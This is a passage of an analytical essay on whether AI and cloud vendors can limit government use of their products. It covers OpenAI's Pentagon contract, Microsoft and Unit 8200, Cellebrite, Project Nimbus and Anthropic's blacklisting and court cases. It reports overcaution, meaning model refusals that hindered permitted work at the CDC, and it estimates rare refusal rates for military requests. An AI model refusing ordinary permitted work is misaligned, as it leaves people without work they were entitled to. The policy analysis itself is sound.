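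Refusals are therefore unusually valuable on a classified network, because they can work even where the vendor cannot see how its model is used. But the Pentagon sought OpenAI models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates", according to a document released through a freedom of information lawsuit and published by The Intercept in September 2026. The phrase appears in an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. A separate document indicates that OpenAI agreed to the update on 6 February 2026.

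OpenAI says the phrase came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. But a government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that statement a few hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, and eventually said the document was not the final text. Neither side has released the final text, and in the classified agreement of 27 February the government blacked out the whole passage under the same heading.

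The denials are specific, so the phrase is probably not in the signed contract. But a vendor can train a model to refuse rarely whether or not a contract requires it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. A military does have a legitimate reason to ask for fewer refusals, because planning lawful strikes is part of its job and the public version of ChatGPT won't help rank targets for a drone strike. A vendor could meet that need by listing the kinds of request that its military model should stop refusing. A general target for low refusals would also discourage the model from refusing to produce the list of protest organisers.

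OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, runs its models in the cloud and has staff with security clearances involved, according to Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'*. If so, it can see more of how its models are used than a vendor that hands over a model for the military to run alone.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry storage and computing power on Azure, its cloud platform. In the spring of 2025, after employees and journalists asked whether the military was using its technology to harm civilians in Gaza, the company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm anyone there or that the ministry had broken the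 company's terms. Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in the Israeli government cloud that other companies ran.

On 6 August *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure. Leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands that July. It is unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200.

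Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and had no good reason, it found an excuse in the archive. Several sources also said that the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked about carrying out attacks.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and sources say Nadella supported building a separate area of Azure for the unit. Microsoft says Nadella attended for ten minutes, the work was about cybersecurity, and it never knew of any recorded calls. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was. But they knew the unit had run out of room for audio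 files, and the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

Microsoft opened another review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the lawyers had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The lawyers had read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened any of the ministry's files.

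The May reviewers could presumably have read the same records. The recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centre, so the blind spots the company listed in May don't explain why it missed them. The difference in August was that reporters had told the reviewers what to look for. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said that some of the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't access because of its promises about customers' privacy. That is true of the recordings, but Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry was paying for without opening any of its files.

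Microsoft had good reason not to open the customer's files. If a cloud company reads one customer's data on suspicion, it could do the same to a hospital, and few governments would store anything with it. But a rule meant to protect privacy also made it harder to find out whether somebody had recorded a whole population's calls. Covington's lawyers worked around this reasonably well by using bills and emails, which provided enough evidence to act on.

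Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services 50 days after the article, but the recordings had reportedly gone by then. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appears to have moved the archive, which held up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Berger (2025), *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli officials told local media the military had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. The officials had a motive to play down the damage, but there is no public evidence that they were wrong.

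Most of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued. Smith said the company would keep protecting Israel's cybersecurity, and the ministry kept other Azure services, software and AI translation. A campaign spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services" for a single unit. Berger asks whether Microsoft objected to the use of its cloud or to the surveillance itself, in which case it might have to worry about Word and Excel as well. Microsoft can reasonably defend supplying Word, which contributes almost nothing to an archive of phone calls, but translation is harder to defend because the military reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate what it intercepted.

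The affair went on for more than a year. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's data protection regulator. Its complaint cites employees' allegations that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports that Microsoft disputed what the council said about its inquiries.

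In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after headquarters investigated whether the local office had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft put the office under its French branch, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Headquarters apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were also breaking its terms and that the local branch was ignoring it. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes the concern as ideological but also commercial, because Microsoft could face lawsuits and fines in Europe.

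Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* repeats the September findings and says the company gave the ministry a chance to show it had complied. Microsoft promises better reviews before signing national security contracts, an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, and a closer look at the security clearances that staff hold in some countries. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that several employees who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were reservists, and that the inquiry examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. An engineer in that position may not want to tell headquarters what the customer is doing, and a clearance can make it illegal to do so.

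Because nobody opened the files, the inquiry could not establish what they contained or how the military used them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) also points out this gap. Some shareholders have other complaints. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that the promised measures have no deadlines and that employees had been raising these risks since 2024. It adds that Microsoft's firing of four workers who joined protests may deter others from reporting abuses. Shareholders are due to vote on 8 December 2026 on a proposal that Microsoft assess how well its human rights checks work. The proposal won just over 26 percent of the vote in 2025.

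### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells tools that police use to unlock phones and copy their contents. The police run the tools on their own premises, so the company has no storage bills to check for signs of misuse. In February 2024 a Serbian journalist, Slaviša Milanov, left his phone at the reception of a police station and later noticed that somebody had changed its settings. Amnesty International's laboratory examined the phone and found traces of Cellebrite's product and of spyware called NoviSpy. Amnesty reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence officers had done the same to other journalists and activists.

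After an investigation, Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It did not name them or say what they would have to do to get the tools back. Three days later, Amnesty reported that the authorities had used Cellebrite's technology on a student protester's phone on 25 December 2024, nine days after Amnesty's original report and two months before the halt.

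Both Cellebrite and Microsoft had relied on outsiders to find the misuse, and both took weeks to respond. But Cellebrite's halt was probably more effective. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that unlocking tools exploit, so a tool that gets no updates soon fails on newer phones. Serbian police could still switch suppliers, but only if they found one with a tool that works as well. Microsoft's customer could copy its archive of recordings to another company's servers without losing any of it.

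### Warn, restrict, suspend or terminate

A vendor that suspects misuse can ask the customer for an explanation, disable one feature or one office's access, suspend the service while it investigates, or end the contract. The vendor needs better evidence to take the more drastic steps.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Unexplained usage, or one credible report | A guilty customer gets time to move its data |
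| Restrict | Credible evidence linking a particular feature or office to misuse | The customer gives the work to another office |
| Suspend | Credible evidence of grave harm that may be continuing, or a refusal to answer | People who rely on the service lose it, perhaps for nothing |
| Terminate | A confirmed serious breach, repeated breaches, or a refused audit | The vendor loses its influence, and a careless rival may take over |

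Microsoft restricted one unit, Cellebrite suspended certain customers, and Paragon terminated its Italian contract. A vendor does not have to restrict, suspend and terminate service in that order. If it learns that an agency is using its software to choose people to kill unlawfully, giving the agency 30 days to comment would be inappropriate.

Suppose the interior ministry's riot police and its missing persons office use the same face search system. A newspaper reports that the riot police are using it to detain about 20 peaceful protesters a month. The vendor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the report is right, and it needs two months to find out. If it suspends the riot police's access at once and they have no substitute, it prevents an expected 16 wrongful detentions (0.4 × 20 × 2). If the report is false, the riot police lose a useful tool for two months, a real but usually bearable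 loss. Waiting for proof is therefore a poor policy, even though the report is probably false.

If the missing persons office uses the system to find five children a month whom it would otherwise miss, suspending service to the whole ministry would leave ten children unfound over the same two months. That loss is certain, but the detentions may not be happening. If the vendor gave the two offices separate accounts at the start, it can avoid this choice by cutting off only the riot police. Microsoft could disable some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions and leave the rest running, so its decision didn't interrupt the work that protects Israeli networks.

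Notice raises a similar problem. Families who rely on a benefits office need the vendor to keep payments running until another supplier takes over, which may take a year, but giving a surveillance programme a year's notice mostly helps the customer keep watching people. Microsoft did not formally warn Unit 8200 in early August, but newspaper reports apparently gave the unit enough warning to move its files. A contract could let the vendor preserve a copy of disputed files, without reading them, until a court or regulator decides who may see them. Few intelligence agencies would sign that, though a benefits office might.

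A vendor also has to say how a customer can regain service, because an agency that can't regain it has less reason to reform. An agency that has dismissed the officers responsible for the misuse and accepted an outside audit has a fair claim to get its service back.

### How an exit right weakens

A vendor's right to end a contract is most useful when the vendor is willing to use it and the customer knows that. The vendor's willingness and the customer's view of it both tend to change as the contract grows. In a hypothetical example, a ministry pays a vendor $2 million in the first year, 2 percent of the vendor's revenue, and could switch to a rival in a month. Five years later it pays $25 million, or 20 percent of the vendor's revenue, and would need 18 months to move its benefits system elsewhere.

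In the first year, the vendor could easily leave, but the ministry has little reason to fear that threat. By the fifth year, losing the vendor would hurt the ministry badly, but the ministry has good reason to think the vendor is bluffing, because leaving would force the vendor to dismiss perhaps a fifth of its staff and might leave thousands of families without benefits. The vendor probably has the most influence somewhere in between. But if it waits until then to raise an early breach, it will have spent several years showing that it tolerates breaches.

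A contract that is small for the whole company can still matter a lot to a local office. Before the war in Gaza, Microsoft expected its work with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine. That averages less than a tenth of one percent of Microsoft's annual revenue of more than $280 billion. But it was a major account for the Israeli office, which employed the people best placed to notice a breach and had the most to lose by reporting one. Globes reports that Microsoft had appointed Haimovich partly to win more government business.

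Customers can also respond to a cut-off by choosing suppliers that have agreed not to cut them off. Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, if they can lose access without notice. Israel had anticipated this danger by 2021, when it signed a $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Google and Amazon called Project Nimbus. The two companies may not suspend or withdraw the government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service, according to a *Guardian* investigation summarised by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The restriction covers security services and military units as well as civilian agencies.

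Google and Amazon cannot cut Israel off because of a change in company policy either, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Israeli officials had worried that activists might press the companies to leave, or that European courts might order them to. Another reported term requires the companies to send Israel a coded signal when they have had to give its data to a foreign authority. The leaked papers include a finalised version of the contract, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Google and Amazon both told Android Authority that they had done nothing illegal.

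In 2024, Google described Nimbus more reassuringly, saying that the ministries using it agree to follow its terms of service (Biddle, 2024, *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*). This may be accurate, since a customer can agree to rules even if the vendor has promised not to cut it off for breaking them. But anyone who read Google's statement would have assumed that a ministry could lose its account for violating the terms.

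Israel had a respectable reason for wanting these terms. Any government that keeps its tax and health records on a foreign company's servers would want assurance that a protest in Seattle couldn't shut down its hospitals. But that doesn't mean an intelligence agency needs the same protection. The companies could have guaranteed the civilian services and kept the right to withdraw from the military ones. Amazon has said very little about this, and according to EFF it did not acknowledge the group's request for information.

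Microsoft never signed a Nimbus contract, which is partly why it could act against Unit 8200. Globes reports that Israeli defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one, mostly for simple applications such as desktop software.

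## When the government rejects the vendor's limits

Before Google and Amazon signed their contracts, Israel persuaded them to give up their right to cut off its service. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up its last two use restrictions when the military was already using Claude for classified work. After Anthropic refused, the government went well beyond canceling the contract, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether it was allowed to do so.

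### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers with a separate usage policy. That policy allowed many uses forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

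That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two that became its red lines. Emil Michael and Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording from December until early March. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

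Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said he had plenty of other vendors, who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

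Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for agencies that depended on them, such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

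Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought somebody had crossed a red line, and that the military would then be relying on a black box controlled by "a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic had fought the dispute through the press, had wanted a role in approving operations, and had questioned the use of Claude during one. The last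 complaint referred to the executive's reported question to Palantir about the Maduro raid.

Almost any military would drop a supplier that could switch off a weapon system during a battle. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company can't see what officials ask Claude, change the model or shut it down once it is on a classified system. It also can't enforce its own two restrictions there, because they existed only in the contract.

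The government then fell back on a better argument. Anthropic decides through training what each new version of Claude will refuse, and a military that wants current AI has to keep taking new versions, so a company with two red lines this year may have four next year. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

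The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, but testing can miss a rare refusal. If a new model refuses one in every 50,000 military requests, testers who try 10,000 have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one refusal. If the forces then send the model a million requests a month, they will get about 20 refusals, and one of them might come at a terrible moment. Claude's safeguards had already caused refusals that hindered work at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

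This argument is flawed because it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than any other black-box model. Accepting the new contract term would not have changed Claude's behaviour, and the government's lawyers said the risk of hidden changes existed "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights. The remaining issue was trust, because the Pentagon thought that a company willing to refuse a contract term on principle might also build its principles into the next model.

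Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. This is a reasonable worry for a military buyer. Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Distrust of a vendor is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a company that makes boots for the military from using Claude.

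The other two complaints are weaker than they appear in the memorandum. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in a hurry would see it as asking permission, so Michael had reason to object. As for the raid, Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude.

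### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the administration then removed its labels from Anthropic and cleared the way for officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Challenges under the second law, from 2018, must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, where a panel declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under that law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

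Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and the appeals court ruled on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 review of military supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
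| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Justified by urgency, and harmless in the end |
| Result | Struck down this designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The narrower one refers to an "adversary", which would be an odd term for an American company with a top secret clearance, while the other refers to "any person", which plainly includes Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product to deny its functions.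 Katsas was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Katsas also answered Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch. He wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", so Anthropic's control over the next version is enough. The appeals court's opinion also relies on Claude's record of refusing tasks for government users.

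The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that malice is not always necessary. But the majority's reading covers nearly every AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and even refusing to explain how to make nerve gas denies a function.

The 2018 law does have a safeguard against such broad use: the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin found nothing in the government's record about which milder measures it had considered. The appeals court nonetheless let Hegseth make "a clean break", because examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor would have been slow and costly. The safeguard will rarely protect anybody if a secretary can skip the search for a milder measure because the search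 is burdensome.

### Punishment for speech or for refusing a term

The two courts contradict each other more directly on free speech. They agree that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety is protected and that the government took serious action against the company, but they disagree about whether the advocacy caused the action.

Lin pointed to the government's statements. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and the private emails had stayed respectful, so Lin concluded that the publicity was what had changed.

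Katsas drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of his opinion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and the negotiations continued. The government acted only when Anthropic refused the term. Katsas thought that Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was about that refusal.

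The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's advocacy or to its restrictions, because both were old and its final refusal was also a public statement. It would help to know how the government would have treated a company that refused quietly, or one that signed and kept criticising. Hegseth threatened the designation in a private meeting on 24 February and offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. That is good evidence for Katsas's view, though newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

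The breadth of the punishment is better evidence for Lin's view. Removing Claude from military systems would have dealt with the refused contract term. Telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or forbidding contractors to buy it for unrelated work, did not make any operation safer. The government's later conduct also fits badly with a real fear of sabotage. Officials kept negotiating, and by April they were discussing how to work with Anthropic's new Mythos model on cybersecurity.

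Lin judged all of these measures together, while the Washington court judged only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth may therefore have excluded Claude mainly because of the contract, and he and Trump may have added the other measures to punish Anthropic. Neither court said this, but it would explain most of the evidence.

The courts also disagreed about notice. Under both laws, the government is supposed to follow certain steps before it acts, but the 2018 law lets it delay notice to the supplier in an urgent case, and Hegseth invoked urgency. The majority thought any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the government's reasons on 19 March and answered them, and Hegseth confirmed the designation on 3 June. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered, because Anthropic could have explained at once that it had no back door. Hegseth's claim of urgency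 is also hard to reconcile with six more months of service.

### Judge Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she didn't decide the speech question. She interpreted "manipulate" by looking at the terms around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe acts by people trying to deceive. She concluded that Congress meant the law to apply to "nefarious actors", not to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

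Henderson was especially worried about the company that replaces Anthropic. Under the majority's reading, that company must accept whatever the secretary demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. This seems right, at least as a description of the power the majority has recognised. A future secretary might use that power sparingly, but a vendor can't count on it.

CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats an open licensing term like hostile interference. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own discussions described a different kind of threat. Frazier's objection is persuasive if legislative history counts for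 much, which some judges deny.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic's supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

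By 20 November the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would. Morse bases this on three major rulings for the executive that the court has reversed since 2018, which is a small sample. A rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go well beyond what the ruling requires, but it may be simpler for contractors than proving that they never used Claude in their military work.

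### Declining to buy, standard terms and compulsion

The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Nobody in the litigation disputes its right to choose its suppliers, and Lin's March order expressly left it free to switch. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Amodei had offered several times to help with the move. Changing suppliers this way would have protected every interest the Pentagon claimed, except perhaps its interest in deterring other vendors.

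A vendor that defends its right to refuse a government customer has no good complaint if the government declines to buy, because the government is doing the same thing. Both sides give up something for their principles, and neither can force the other to give way.

Standard contract terms put more pressure on vendors, because a vendor can't avoid them by selling to a different agency. Hegseth's January order covers the military, while the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates terms that much of the civilian government uses. In March 2026, the GSA published a draft AI clause that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a product for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also prohibit the product from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies.

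Under Hegseth's order, a vendor gives up a promise from the customer that it usually can't check. Under the GSA's draft, it would also have to remove refusals from the model, and on a closed network those may be the only limits that work without the customer's help. The draft would cover agencies that handle benefits, taxes and medical records, where few people have thought about red lines. The GSA can fairly reply that a benefits office shouldn't have to study each vendor's views before it uses a chatbot, but it could address this by asking vendors to list their refusals in advance.

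The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, would go further still. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. Hegseth raised it as an alternative to the designation. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since using the Act would imply that Claude is essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it is a danger to it.

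It is unclear how much the act would have let him demand. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic would have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government would have replied that it was asking for the model it already had, without the restrictions. Forcing Anthropic to train a different model, without its usual values, would have been harder to justify, because the act mostly governs who gets a product first.

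A company legally compelled to supply a tool, like a bank teller forced to open the vault at gunpoint, bears much less responsibility than one that signs willingly. It would still have to decide whether to fight the order in court.

### Limits set by Congress

Most of these conflicts would be easier to resolve if Congress decided which uses of AI to forbid. Because an "any lawful use" clause covers only legal uses, a statute against a particular use would limit every supplier's contract without renegotiation. A rival could not take business from a vendor by offering the forbidden use. Officials could no longer complain that an unelected executive had set the rule, and vendors that want limits would seek them from Congress, where Jeremy Waldron and Sam Altman think such questions belong.

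Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked at the Pentagon, introduced a bill of this kind in March 2026. Her AI Guardrails Act would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans and to launch nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions are close to Anthropic's red lines.

Congress usually sets such limits in the defence authorization act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades. The bill for 2027 is the first since the dispute began. A limit's strength depends heavily on its form. The act for 2025 declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The principle is sensible, but declaring it as policy doesn't create an offence or let anyone sue, and a later administration could interpret it loosely.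 A ban on funding a forbidden use would be stronger, because officials need Congress's money and auditors can trace it.

Congress would run into the same drafting difficulties as a vendor's lawyers. It would probably also allow emergency waivers, which might matter more than the ban. But Congress can hold classified hearings, demand reports from officials who would never show them to a supplier, and correct bad wording the following year.

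Congress may also decide against the vendor, either by rejecting its limits or by requiring every military supplier to accept any lawful use. Such a requirement would be much harder to resist than Hegseth's memorandum. If Congress merely fails to act, a vendor can infer very little, since most bills fail, usually for lack of time.

Congress could also settle the argument between Katsas and Henderson by changing "any person" in the 2018 law to "an adversary", the term the older law uses. The government would then find it much harder to use the 2018 law against a domestic supplier's open contract terms, but the Pentagon could still decline to buy.

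### What a public limit protects and what it exposes

Anthropic lost the contract because of its public refusal, which also led to a designation that it says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Companies with no public objections took over the work. These losses don't by themselves show that Anthropic should have kept quiet.

But publishing a limit early did help. The Pentagon accepted the two restrictions in 2025, gave Anthropic a clearance and kept using Claude, so it could hardly say later that the company had unexpectedly introduced them during a war. Lin relied on that history. Customers and employees could also see that Anthropic was refusing two kinds of use and had not objected to a particular president's war. If Anthropic had first raised the limits after the Maduro raid, Michael's charge that it wanted a veto over operations would have been much stronger.

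A published limit protects the vendor best when both sides can still walk away with little loss. If a police force reads the vendor's rules before signing and objects to them, it can buy elsewhere, and the vendor loses one sale. The protection is weaker once the customer depends on the product, because the limit then creates a problem that officials must solve and can blame on the vendor. It is weakest when the customer can hurt the vendor's other business.

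Suppose refusing a term would normally lose a vendor, at most, a military contract worth $100 million a year. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the customer will respond with a designation that costs the vendor another $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $300 million. Many vendors would keep a limit at a cost of $100 million but abandon it at $300 million. Anthropic faced a real risk of this kind. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and Lin's order stopped most of the measures within a month, but a smaller company might not have survived that long.

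The Washington ruling also leaves a gap in the protection for speech. The government may not punish a vendor for saying in public that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. But it can ask for a contract that allows any lawful use, and exclude a vendor that refuses to sign. Under the majority's reasoning, the First Amendment does not protect that refusal.

A vendor can train its model to refuse a use or only prohibit that use in writing, and each approach has a drawback. Trained refusals still work on a closed network, but the appeals court called them manipulation. A written prohibition alone gives the government less reason to fear a sudden failure, but the vendor will probably never know if somebody breaks it. Anthropic faced both problems. It couldn't enforce its two restrictions inside Claude Gov, and the court upheld the company's exclusion partly because Anthropic trains Claude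 to refuse other things.

Asking questions can also be dangerous for a vendor. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that hears its product may have contributed to harm should find out what happened. Yet Michael's memorandum cited one executive's question about a raid as evidence of a hostile posture. A vendor would be in a better position if it had a written right to ask and a named official to ask, instead of having an executive call a contractor, but the customer may still resent the question.

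The ruling also affects vendors that have never announced a limit. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without findings or process, and a group of AI workers warned that people who understand the technology would stop discussing its dangers in public. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a vendor may keep its limit private or too vague for any official to object to. That might protect it from a memorandum like Michael's, but customers would then discover the limit only when they reached it, perhaps during an operation. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid that kind of surprise.
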